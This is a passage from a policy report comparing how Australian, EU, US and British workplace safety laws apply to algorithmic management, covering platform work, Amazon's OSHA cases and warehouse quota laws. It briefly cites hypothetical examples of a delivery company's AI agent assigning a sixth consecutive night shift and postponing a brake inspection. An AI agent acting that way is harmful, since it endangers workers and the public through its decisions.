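Section 276D of the Act requires the minister to review the New South Wales provisions if the national model laws come to deal with substantially the same subject, and to determine whether the model laws protect workers better. Section 276E requires a separate review 12 months after that section starts, with a report to Parliament within 18 months. Section 276E is among the provisions awaiting proclamation, so the 12 months have not begun.

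The model laws do not yet have an equivalent of section 21A. The review that the ACTU welcomed in October 2026 calls for a national AI strategy, but a strategy would not change the model laws, so it would not trigger section 276D.

Victoria approached the subject through proposed rules on surveillance. In November 2025 its government gave in-principle support to 15 of the 18 recommendations from an inquiry into workplace surveillance, according to the law firm HFW. One would require employers to ensure human oversight of certain automated decisions that use surveillance data. The government's July 2026 proposal included a ban on using biometric data to read workers' emotions. The ban would apply whether or not the practice endangered anyone's health, while section 21A leaves the business to assess and control the risk. That government lost office in November 2026, and its successor is free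 to drop the proposal.

Pekarek and Healy suggest that other governments could copy the New South Wales approach. They want the federal government to go further and write a principle of "digital dignity" into the Fair Work Act, with rights for workers to scrutinise the technology that organises their work. The federal draft of November 2026 is only a best-practice guide. A guide can show a manager how to check an automated roster, but no regulator can prosecute a business simply for ignoring it.

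## The EU Platform Work Directive and its safety article

The EU adopted a safety duty for management software in October 2024, sixteen months before New South Wales passed its Act. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, applies only to digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Article 12 requires platforms to assess how their automated systems could harm workers, and bans them from using those systems to put "undue pressure" on workers. But the article protects only people with employee status, and platforms usually treat their couriers and drivers as self-employed.

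### Which companies count as platforms

A company is a digital labour platform if its service meets four conditions:

- the company provides it at least partly at a distance, for example through a website or app
- a customer requests it
- organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential part of it
- it involves automated systems that monitor those people, or that make or support decisions about them

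The directive covers platform work done in the EU, whether online or on the street, and regardless of where the company has its headquarters. It excludes services whose main purpose is to share assets, such as holiday flats.

These conditions cover more than taxis and food delivery. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the model has spread to cleaning, care and translation. The delivery company whose AI agent assigned a sixth consecutive night shift would probably count as a platform if its customers book online, but the warehouse with 200 pickers probably would not if it only stores and packs its owner's goods.

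### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12, a platform must:

- evaluate the risks that its automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' safety and health, particularly accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks
- assess whether the systems' safeguards are appropriate for those risks, given the specific work environment
- introduce appropriate preventive and protective measures
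- inform and consult workers or their representatives, and let them participate, as the Framework Directive requires
- not use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical and mental health
- take preventive measures to protect workers, including from violence and harassment, and provide effective ways to report problems

The article also covers any other automated system that makes or supports decisions affecting workers "in any manner". It would therefore apply when the delivery company's agent postponed a brake inspection, even though the agent gave the driver no instruction. As in New South Wales, the company would still have the duty if a person approved the agent's decisions.

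The duties to evaluate risks and prevent harm largely repeat the Framework Directive, which already protects platforms' employees. Article 12 makes clear that a platform can't leave its algorithm out of the assessment. The ban on undue pressure goes further. Unlike section 21A in New South Wales, it is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, so a platform could not defend undue pressure by showing that avoiding it was too expensive.

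The directive does not define "undue pressure", and most paid work involves some pressure. The ban covers undue pressure and anything that "otherwise puts at risk" workers' health. A platform could argue that "otherwise" makes pressure unlawful only when it endangers health. A worker could reply that this reading makes the words "undue pressure" redundant. The platform's reading fits the wording better, but no court has settled the question.

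An inspector could start by asking what happens to someone who works at a safe speed or refuses a dangerous job. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Human Rights Watch research in about a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A rating system with that effect would breach the ban, whichever of the two ways it is read.

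Article 28 allows member states to let unions and employers agree on arrangements that differ from Article 12, provided those arrangements respect workers' overall protection. An agreement could improve on the directive by setting a minimum delivery time for each distance. But a weak union might accept tighter deadlines in return for higher pay, and it is unclear how far the "overall" protection condition permits that exchange.

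### How a courier can gain employee status

Articles 4 to 6 make it easier for people to show that they are employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform must prove otherwise. What happens in practice matters more than what the contract calls the relationship. The relevant facts include the platform's use of algorithms, so tracking couriers and penalising them for refusing orders could help show that they are employees.

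Workers can start proceedings to settle their employment status, and an authority that suspects misclassification must act on its own initiative. Member states must carry out inspections and provide authorities with training and technical expertise in algorithmic management. But national law decides what counts as direction and control, so two couriers using the same app in different countries could be classified differently.

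The presumption does not apply in criminal, tax or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it. Where a safety breach is a crime, a prosecutor may therefore have to prove employee status without the presumption, or wait for another court to decide it. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so it will not help a courier who was injured before then.

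Subcontracting creates another problem, because a courier may work for a small contractor while the platform's app sets the pace. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines this arrangement in German food delivery and supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ couriers directly. Article 3 of the directive allows subcontracting but requires member states to give subcontracted workers the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform, where appropriate by making the platform and the contractor jointly liable.

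Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors. Even if all these workers gained employee status, Article 12 would still not cover the many others who are genuinely self-employed.

### Protection for everyone who works through a platform

The directive distinguishes "platform workers", who have or should have employee status, from "persons performing platform work", a term that also includes the self-employed. This distinction decides which articles a courier can use:

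| Articles | Subject | Who has protection | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Employment status | Anyone whose status is in dispute | Courts and authorities under national law |
| 7 | Limits on the use of personal data | Everyone | Data protection authorities |
| 8–10 | Data impact assessments, transparency and human oversight | Everyone | Data protection authorities for data matters; other national authorities for the rest |
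| 11 | Explanations and human review | Everyone except "business users" | The same authorities as for Articles 8–10 |
| 12 | Safety and health | Employees only | Authorities under national law, such as labour inspectorates |
| 13–14 | Information and consultation on new systems | Employees only | Authorities under national law |

Article 7 bans some practices whether or not they harm anyone's health. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on people's emotional state or private conversations, to collect data on them while they are not working or offering to work, or to predict whether they will join a union. These bans would cover a platform that secretly read a courier's private messages, which a safety duty may miss.

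The directive bans platforms from processing personal data to infer someone's state of health or psychological state. This could also make some safety measures harder, because a camera that detects drowsiness in drivers might make such an inference. A platform could instead reduce fatigue by limiting how many hours the app lets someone work.

Article 9 requires platforms to explain what their systems monitor, which decisions the systems make or support, and how much weight the systems give to the main factors. People must receive this information by their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and whenever they ask. National authorities can demand a detailed version at any time, so a safety inspector could ask how much an app rewards speed.

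Under Article 10, a platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. It must employ enough trained people to oversee its automated systems, and those people must have authority to override decisions. Only a human may suspend a worker's account or end their contract.

Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They can also ask the platform to review a decision that seriously affects them, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The article has an exception for business users, which refers to a separate EU regulation on online platforms and could exclude some self-employed people who sell services to consumers through an app.

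### Who enforces the safety article

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where personal data is involved. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. This is the higher of the maximum fines in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Even without the new directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, Simet and Bacciarelli report.

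The directive does not name an authority for Article 12 or set a maximum fine. Each member state must choose penalties that are effective, dissuasive and proportionate to how serious the breach is, how long it lasts and how many workers it affects. A platform could therefore be fined more for failing to explain a dangerous pay formula than for using it.

Dividing enforcement in this way also splits the evidence between authorities. A data protection authority may learn how an app calculates pay, while a labour inspectorate receives reports of crashes. Article 24 requires the authorities to cooperate and exchange relevant information, including inspection findings. Under Article 21, courts or authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose evidence it controls, and courts can order this even if the evidence is confidential.

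### A bonus for fast deliveries

In a hypothetical example, a courier app pays €4 per delivery. It adds a bonus of €1 per delivery if the courier's average delivery time over a shift is under 25 minutes, or €2 if it is under 20.

A courier who stops at red lights averages 24 minutes per delivery, completes 20 deliveries in an eight-hour shift and earns €100, including the bonus. A courier who runs the lights averages just over 19 minutes, completes 25 deliveries and earns €150. Without the bonus, the first courier would earn €80 and the second €100. The bonus therefore raises the reward for running red lights from €20 a shift to €50.

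If these couriers are employees, Article 12 requires the platform to evaluate the risk of crashes, the stress of working against a clock, and the strain of riding fast with a heavy bag. The platform could compare crash reports with couriers' average times and ask couriers how they reach the 20-minute threshold.

A message telling couriers to ride carefully is hardly an appropriate safeguard on its own when following it costs them €50 a shift. The platform could base its time targets on lawful riding speeds and stop the clock while couriers wait at restaurants. Removing the bonus would help, but couriers paid per delivery would still earn €20 more a shift by speeding. Hourly pay would remove that incentive too. If the platform finds that the bonus causes crashes and keeps it unchanged, it breaches the ban on endangering workers.

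If the same couriers are self-employed, Article 12 does not apply. The platform must still explain the bonus under Article 9 and evaluate its effects under Article 10. That evaluation might reveal the crashes, but Article 10 requires the platform to correct its system only if it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights. A dangerous bonus that the platform explains clearly may meet neither condition unless national law gives self-employed couriers a right to safe work. Although couriers can find out exactly how much money they lose by stopping at a red light, the directive gives them no clear right to a safer bonus formula.

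Self-employed couriers may also find it harder to ignore the bonus. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Most delivery platforms in France classify their workers as self-employed.

The self-employed courier's best option under the directive is to claim employee status, using the bonus and the app's tracking as evidence of control. If the claim succeeded, Article 12 would apply. But the platform might give up other forms of control, such as fixed shifts, to keep its couriers self-employed while retaining the bonus. Australia's safety duty has an advantage here because it does not depend on an employment contract.

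### Transposition by December 2026

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met that deadline, according to a report on the news site EUobserver, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article based on EUobserver's count, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

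On 1 December Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries: Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. EUobserver also lists Lithuania, which may have finished in the last days or been missing from the sources Simet and Bacciarelli used. Lithuania's entry is less well supported than the other three because it rests only on the EUobserver report.

Some other countries have implemented part of the directive. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, while France's labour minister had said the country would be late.

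The delay matters for couriers in these countries because a worker normally cannot use a directive to sue a private company before national law implements it. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. In Germany, general safety law still protects an employed courier. A courier whose employee status is in dispute loses more from the delay, because the directive's presumption of employment would have helped to establish that status.

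The European Commission can begin infringement proceedings by sending a government a letter of formal notice. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and then take the case to the Court of Justice, which alone can rule definitively that a state has breached EU law. The Court can also impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive protecting whistleblowers late. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for delays with a directive on work-life balance.

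The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on deadline day the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission had already spent two years helping them through workshops and an expert group. Fines may push governments to act, but they do not compensate couriers who crash before the rules are adopted.

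The Commission will also have to check the laws that member states adopt late. Stawiska reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason to reduce the general protection that platform workers already have.

### The European Parliament's request for rules in every workplace

Companies that are not platforms also use software to manage people. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU, including some somewhat above the usual size limit, used AI or algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing EU laws leave gaps. A roster can comply with the GDPR and still overload people, and the EU AI Act does not cover every tool used to manage workers.

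The European Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), it requested a proposal covering every worker and employer in the EU. It noted that the Platform Work Directive leaves workers outside platforms less protected, even though software increasingly manages them too.

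The resolution calls for a health and safety assessment of every new AI or algorithmic management system in the workplace, and of every significant change to an existing one. Employers would be responsible for these assessments under the Framework Directive and would have to keep monitoring the risks. Parliament justified this by warning that pressure to perform can contribute to heart disease, muscle and joint disorders and exhaustion, and can lead workers to ignore safety alerts.

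For the warehouse, this would mean an assessment before it introduced the target-setting software and another before the supplier stopped adjusting targets for heavy items. Parliament also wants employers to consult workers about updates that directly affect their pay, evaluation, tasks or hours. The consultation would cover work intensity and the effects on health and safety.

The requested law would also extend bans like those in Article 7 to ordinary workplaces. For example, employers could not process data on workers' emotional or neurological states or track their location outside working hours. Parliament asked for lighter administrative burdens on small employers and for an assessment of the effects on competitiveness before any proposal.

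The European Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). It was already preparing a broader initiative, the Quality Jobs Act, which may include rules on algorithmic management.

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission does not appear to have published a proposal for the Quality Jobs Act by 5 December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. Adoption would make it a formal proposal, which Parliament and national governments would then have to negotiate.

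The European Commission's plans are therefore known mainly from its consultations. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for possible action. On AI, the Commission wants to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. Under a separate heading on health and safety, it proposes to address psychosocial hazards, including sexual harassment, and to update the rules for people who work away from traditional offices.

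Because the consultation puts AI and psychosocial hazards under different headings, the Act could address both without requiring employers to assess the psychosocial risks of their software. For example, under a transparency rule, a picker would learn how the warehouse calculates the target, but the target could still be dangerously high. The Framework Directive already covers psychosocial risks from software, so a new safety provision would help mainly by naming them, as Article 12 does.

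Some parts of the initiative may not be binding. Agence Europe, a news agency, reported in December 2025 that the Act might be a single law or a package that included non-legislative measures. In July 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) criticised the Commission for often listing non-legislative options and demanded binding rules.

The employers' group BusinessEurope is more sceptical. It considers European jobs generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape (2026) in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Pape reports that the Commission might also simplify administrative requirements and clarify how new rules on algorithmic management would fit with existing laws.

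Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, and the suspension of harmful systems. They would hold employers responsible for software they buy, while keeping suppliers accountable for faults. They also want unions to negotiate over how employers design and introduce these systems, because workers have little influence if they hear about software only shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to predict the effect across Europe, but the result is some evidence that consultation need not make technology less productive.

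Even a strong proposal would take years to reach workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were not due until December 2026. At the same pace, member states would have until the end of 2031 to put a directive proposed this month into national law.

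## General safety duties without an AI clause in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has added AI to its main workplace safety statute, so regulators must apply general duties from 1970 and 1974 to management software. The American duty covers only hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, which excludes most psychosocial hazards. The British duty covers stress, but the regulator's published work on AI mostly concerns machinery and industrial processes.

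### What an American regulator must prove

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to follow detailed standards on particular hazards. Where no standard applies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, can rely on the Act's general duty clause. Congress intended the clause as a catch-all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. No standard covers management software or strains from lifting and repetition. OSHA issued an ergonomics standard in 2000, but Congress repealed it the next year.

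OSHA (2003) lists four elements that it must prove in a general duty case:

1. The employer left its employees exposed to a workplace hazard.
2. The hazard was recognised.
3. Death or serious physical harm was the actual or likely result.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

OSHA must also show that the employer knew or should have known of the violation. The fourth element is a particular burden because OSHA has to prove that a fix is feasible, as Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* explains. When OSHA enforces a detailed standard, by contrast, an employer that contests the case has to explain why the required measures are not feasible. Another article in the trade magazine, *OSHA’s General Duty Clause*, gives the four-part test as one reason why so few of OSHA's citations (formal notices that allege a violation) are issued under the clause.

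Suppose software at a call centre times every pause, and several employees have panic attacks before work. OSHA might be able to show that the hazard is recognised, because it can rely on voluntary industry standards, and ISO 45003 lists psychosocial hazards of this kind. The case would probably fail on the third element, since panic attacks and lost sleep are not physical harm in the ordinary sense. Long-term stress can contribute to heart disease, but OSHA would have to prove that this employer's monitoring was likely to cause it. The modest average link that Müller and colleagues found across Europe would not be enough to prove that. In Australia, by contrast, the monitoring would count as a hazard if it "may" cause psychological harm.

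The American clause can still apply to software that leads to physical injury, for example when pickers lift heavy boxes alone because waiting for help would put them behind their target. But it protects only the employer's own employees, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, so it does not cover a self-employed courier.

### The federal case against Amazon

OSHA's largest ergonomics case began with referrals from federal prosecutors in New York. Inspectors visited six Amazon warehouses in July and August 2022. In January 2023 OSHA cited three of them, in Florida, Illinois and New York, and proposed penalties of $60,269, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*. Part of that sum was for a separate hazard at the Florida warehouse, where objects could strike workers.

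On 1 February OSHA cited the other three warehouses, in Colorado, Idaho and New York, and proposed another $46,875 in penalties, the maximum for three serious violations according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Hit With New Round of Federal OSHA Safety Violations* (2023). Later that month a seventh site received a citation for $15,625 after a worker complained of injuries related to processing speed, ISHN (2023) reported. By August OSHA had cited Amazon six times that year and had 18 inspections open.

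OSHA's *US Department of Labor finds Amazon exposed workers to unsafe conditions* (2023) attributes the risk of back injuries and other strains to frequent lifting, heavy items, awkward movements and long hours. Doug Parker, who led OSHA, said that Amazon had designed its processes "for speed but not safety". The Strategic Organizing Center, the union coalition, said OSHA had directly connected Amazon's monitoring and discipline to the injuries. OSHA's announcements describe what workers had to lift and how often, but do not mention monitoring, discipline or the software that set the rate.

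OSHA and Amazon settled in December 2024, a month before trials in ten cases were due to start. A judge had already ruled that OSHA could seek changes at Amazon's warehouses nationwide. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), OSHA withdrew the ergonomic citations at nine sites and kept one at Waukegan, Illinois, raising its penalty from $15,625 to $145,000. Penalties for the ten ergonomic citations had originally totaled $156,250, so Amazon paid 93% of that amount while accepting one violation. That violation concerned workers who sorted televisions, for whom Amazon had not done enough to apply its own policies on sliding heavy items, using pallet jacks and lifting in teams.

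The settlement also set terms for Amazon's warehouses and delivery stations wherever federal OSHA has jurisdiction. Amazon agreed to:

- appoint a trained person to lead on ergonomics at each site
- assess each site's ergonomic risks every year, and again after a change that increases them
- put in place feasible controls that materially reduce the risk
- train workers and let them raise concerns anonymously
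- meet OSHA twice a year to discuss injury trends

These obligations do not explicitly cover quotas, monitoring or discipline. Algorithms appear in the settlement only as safety measures, such as software that tells workers which aisles have free space so they do not have to rearrange shelves. A higher pick target could still require a new risk assessment, because more repetitions an hour put more strain on the body. But Amazon would first decide for itself whether an assessment was needed, and OSHA might not hear about the new target.

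Under the settlement, OSHA must also respond to a complaint about ergonomic hazards by first emailing it to Amazon, which has two weeks to reply with its risk assessments and the measures it has taken or plans to take. If OSHA is satisfied that Amazon has addressed the hazard, it will not inspect the site or issue a citation. It can still inspect if it believes further controls are feasible and would materially reduce the risk. OSHA may skip this procedure in some cases, such as after a death or hospital admission.

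Amazon emphasised that the settlement did not order it to adopt new safety controls. The US Department of Labor said that the settlement would improve conditions for several hundred thousand workers and that the department could enforce it in court. Many of the obligations begin with a promise to "continue" something, which supports Amazon's claim. The government gained the legal power to enforce a programme that Amazon had been running voluntarily.

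The settlement lasts two years, so it expires in December 2026 unless the parties have extended it. According to Phillips and Paulsen (2024), in *OSHA reaches largest-of-its-kind settlement with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*, it did not affect the New York prosecutors' separate investigation into whether Amazon had concealed injuries, which Amazon denied.

### Washington State's case about pace

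Because OSHA settled, no federal judge decided whether Amazon's pace of work breached the general duty. Washington State, which enforces its own safety law, took that question to a hearing. In March 2022 its regulator cited an Amazon warehouse in Kent for a wilful violation and proposed a $60,000 fine. The regulator's ergonomists found that 10 of the 12 processes they examined created a serious risk of injury, partly because of the speed required (Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, 2022).

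The regulator linked speed to injury more directly than OSHA had. In a later citation over a site in Sumner, quoted in The Columbian, it said the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training". This is a strong argument against relying on training, because a worker who knows how to lift safely still needs time to do it.

After a year-long hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out four earlier citations against Amazon in July 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Says Washington State Injury Case Has Been Dismissed* (2024), Amazon said the judge had found too little evidence that its pace was hazardous. A retail trade group's summary, Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), says the judge also found no substantial link between the high injury rates and specific jobs. The state's appeals board upheld the decision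 in October, and the regulator planned to appeal to the Superior Court, according to HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024).

The regulator lost even though it had evidence of physical injuries, its own ergonomists and some of the highest warehouse injury rates in the country. A case about stress would start with less evidence. The ruling also shows that a site's total injury rate proves little under a general duty. The regulator needed evidence about each job, such as injuries per hour among people doing the same task at different speeds.

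### Warehouse quota laws

Some states have avoided this problem by regulating the quota itself. California passed the first of these laws in 2021. The law requires warehouse employers to give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the possible discipline for missing it (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). The law also bars employers from enforcing a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law.

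Simple arithmetic can reveal a breach of the rule on breaks. Suppose a warehouse expects 1,500 items in a ten-hour shift, or 150 an hour, and the law entitles pickers to an hour of breaks. Anyone who takes the full hour must pick about 167 items in each of the remaining nine. If most people can pick no more than 150 an hour, they can meet the quota only by giving up their breaks. An inspector can establish this from the quota and the scanner records, without proving that anyone got hurt.

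In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner issued Amazon two citations for failing to provide written quotas. The office counted 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at another, and fined Amazon $100 for each, 404 Media reported. The $5,901,700 total was about 40 times what Amazon paid in the federal settlement. The commissioner had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those that broke the law a chance to correct their practices, but said that Amazon "declined to engage", according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

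Amazon said it had no fixed quotas and appealed, Weber reported in *California fines Amazon nearly $6M, alleging illegal work quotas at 2 warehouses*. Amazon told the commissioner that it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that this was still a quota, because workers must keep up a certain speed or face discipline.

The commissioner's reading fits how a ranking works. If software flags the slowest 5% of 200 pickers each week, it flags ten people however fast everyone works. When the others speed up, a picker whose pace was acceptable last week can fall into the bottom ten without slowing down. These workers need to know the threshold at least as much as workers with a fixed target do. If employers could avoid the law by replacing quotas with rankings, many would have a reason to do so.

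New York followed with two laws. The first, signed in December 2022, requires employers to disclose quotas and bars quotas that interfere with legally protected breaks, according to the Teamsters (2022), the union that helped draft it. The second, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, took effect on 1 June 2025, QNS (2024) reported. It requires warehouse employers to run a programme to find and reduce the risk of strains and repetitive injuries. Minnesota has a similar warehouse law, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *New Push to Reduce Injuries Among Warehouse Workers*.

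Enforcement in New York has been slow. On 6 October 2026 a coalition of unions and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS*, 2026). In early November the department opened an investigation into JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with 6,000 workers, but the state has not announced any findings. In Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, workers say Amazon has sidestepped one of the laws and ignored the other. The foundation supports the union's campaign.

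One of those workers, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly hit a hand on a metal shelf while grabbing items and developed trigger finger, a condition in which fingers lock in one position. Bzezi was off work for nearly a year and a half. A written quota that kept the same pace would not have prevented this injury, but an assessment of the job under the second law might have led to a different shelf or a slower rate.

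Quota laws are easier to enforce than the general duty clause because the state can count missing notices. They are also much narrower, covering warehouses but not call centres, hospitals or delivery routes. An employer can keep a dangerous target if it tells workers how dangerous the target is and still lets them take breaks and follow safety law.

### How the British duty applies to AI

The employer's duty in section 2 of Britain's 1974 Act extends to systems of work, so it covers the warehouse's target-setting software. Section 3 also protects people who are not employees, so the delivery company whose AI agent postponed the brake inspection would have had a duty to the cyclist as well as to the driver.

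The British duty is easier to enforce than the American clause in two ways. First, it has no threshold of serious physical harm, and the Act's definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. Second, once a prosecutor has proved that a risk existed, section 40 requires the employer to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A warehouse in Leeds would have to justify its refusal to lower the target, whereas in Florida OSHA would have to prove that a lower target was feasible.

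The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, agrees that the Act needs no AI clause. In its statement on AI, HSE says that the law sets goals without prescribing methods and so applies to any technology. When a use of AI affects health and safety, employers must assess it and control the risks, including cyber security threats. HSE wants businesses to manage AI risk "in the same way as any other risk".

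The statement does not mention stress, workload or algorithmic management. Most of its examples come from industry, such as construction trials, machinery standards, nuclear sites and pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets. One research project, on how people perform when they leave their thinking to AI, is also relevant to office work. According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, HSE has studied about 250 uses of AI and identified four areas, one of which includes worker monitoring.

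At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill of the union Unite said that workplaces were using AI excessively to monitor workers, and asked what HSE was doing about it. British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM* reports that HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, defended monitoring for safety, for example to spot someone who steps out of a safe area. Albon accepted that it could become "Big Brother" if employers used it for wider purposes. Her defence doesn't cover many of the systems that worry unions, because they exist to measure output.

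HSE's existing method for assessing work-related stress would fit those systems. HSE tells employers to assess the risk of stress as they would any other risk, and its Management Standards, introduced in 2004, cover six areas: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. The first two match Karasek's model, and an employer could use them to examine a pick rate or a log of pauses. The standards are voluntary, but employers have a legal duty to assess the risk.

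HSE has enforced that duty before, ordering a hospital trust in West Dorset in 2003 to assess the stress on its staff. It generally investigates stress only when there is evidence that a number of people are affected, a condition that is easier to meet when software manages a whole site. However, inspectors may not learn of the problem, because employers must report certain injuries and diseases to HSE but not stress-related illness.

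The Health and Safety Executive's account of its AI work lists research, trials, standards and guidance, but no enforcement action over an algorithmic system. An inspector could have handled a problem with such a system as an ordinary case of stress or unsafe lifting without recording that software was involved, but even then British employers have no published case to learn from.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, suggests that the problem extends beyond HSE. The committee heard that AI systems flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates the regulators.

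### How much depends on recognising psychosocial harm

The effect of the different laws is clearest when they are applied to the same practices:

| Practice | US general duty clause | US warehouse quota laws | British general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pick rate that injures backs | Covered, but the regulator must prove the danger and a feasible fix | Covered if the employer hides the rate, or if it prevents breaks or safe work | Covered |
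| Timing every pause, which causes panic attacks | Probably not covered | Covered only as part of a quota | Covered as a risk of stress |
| Reading messages secretly, without making anyone ill | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Whether safety law can be used against monitoring and automated discipline depends almost entirely on whether it treats psychological harm as a safety matter. This matters less for a dangerous pace of work, because sprains and crash injuries count as physical harm everywhere. But a regulator that can act only on the physical injury has to wait for stronger proof than one that can also act on the workload.

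Adding the New South Wales clause to the American Act would therefore change little. OSHA could name the algorithm in a citation but would still have to prove that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A larger effect would require Congress to change the kind of harm that the American duty covers, or a state to limit pace and monitoring directly, as the quota laws have begun to do.

Britain could do much more without new legislation. In its December 2025 statement, the regulator HSE promised only to keep developing its approach, but it now plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI. If that guidance tells employers to include targets, monitoring and automated warnings in their stress assessments, inspectors will have a clear basis for asking to see the results.

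## Who owes the duty and to whom

The case for regulating AI through safety duties depends on the duty falling on someone who can control the risk. In Australia this is largely true of the deployer, because the main duty binds whoever runs the business and protects contractors and the public as well as employees. It is much less certain for the developer, because Australia's upstream duties apply to those who design or supply "plant", and it is unclear whether plant includes software.

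### Businesses, workers and other people

The NSW *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* places the main duty on a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU), and that "person" can be a company. The business doesn't have to seek a profit, so charities and government agencies are PCBUs too. A group of volunteers that employs nobody is not a PCBU, and neither is someone who is only a worker or officer in another person's business.

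A worker is anyone who carries out work "in any capacity" for a PCBU. The Act's examples include employees, contractors, subcontractors, labour-hire staff, students on work experience and volunteers. The duty extends to workers whose activities the business only influences or directs. Section 19(2) separately protects "other persons", such as customers and passers-by, from risks from the business's work.

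These definitions protect many people whom employer-based laws miss. Under them, a courier who signs up to a delivery app as an independent contractor is still a worker. The EU's platform safety article and the American general duty clause would protect that courier only if they were an employee. If the courier rides for a small subcontractor, the Australian duty can bind both the subcontractor and the platform, because the app influences the work through deadlines and ratings.

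If a platform's app penalises late deliveries, the platform has a weak argument that couriers work for the restaurants and that it only passes on orders. Still, in Safe Work Australia's review of the model laws, some unions and safety professionals asked for the duties to be amended to address digital labour platforms.

Couriers also have duties. Self-employed people must look after their own safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and every worker must take reasonable care not to endanger others. A courier who runs red lights to earn a bonus may therefore breach the Act, but this does not excuse a platform that set the bonus.

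### When several businesses share the duty

Suppose 50 of the warehouse's 200 pickers come from a labour-hire company. Both companies owe those pickers the duty, neither can transfer it to the other, and each must use whatever control it has. The warehouse can lower the target. The labour-hire company can't change the software, but it can ask about the target before sending anyone and withdraw its pickers if too many get hurt.

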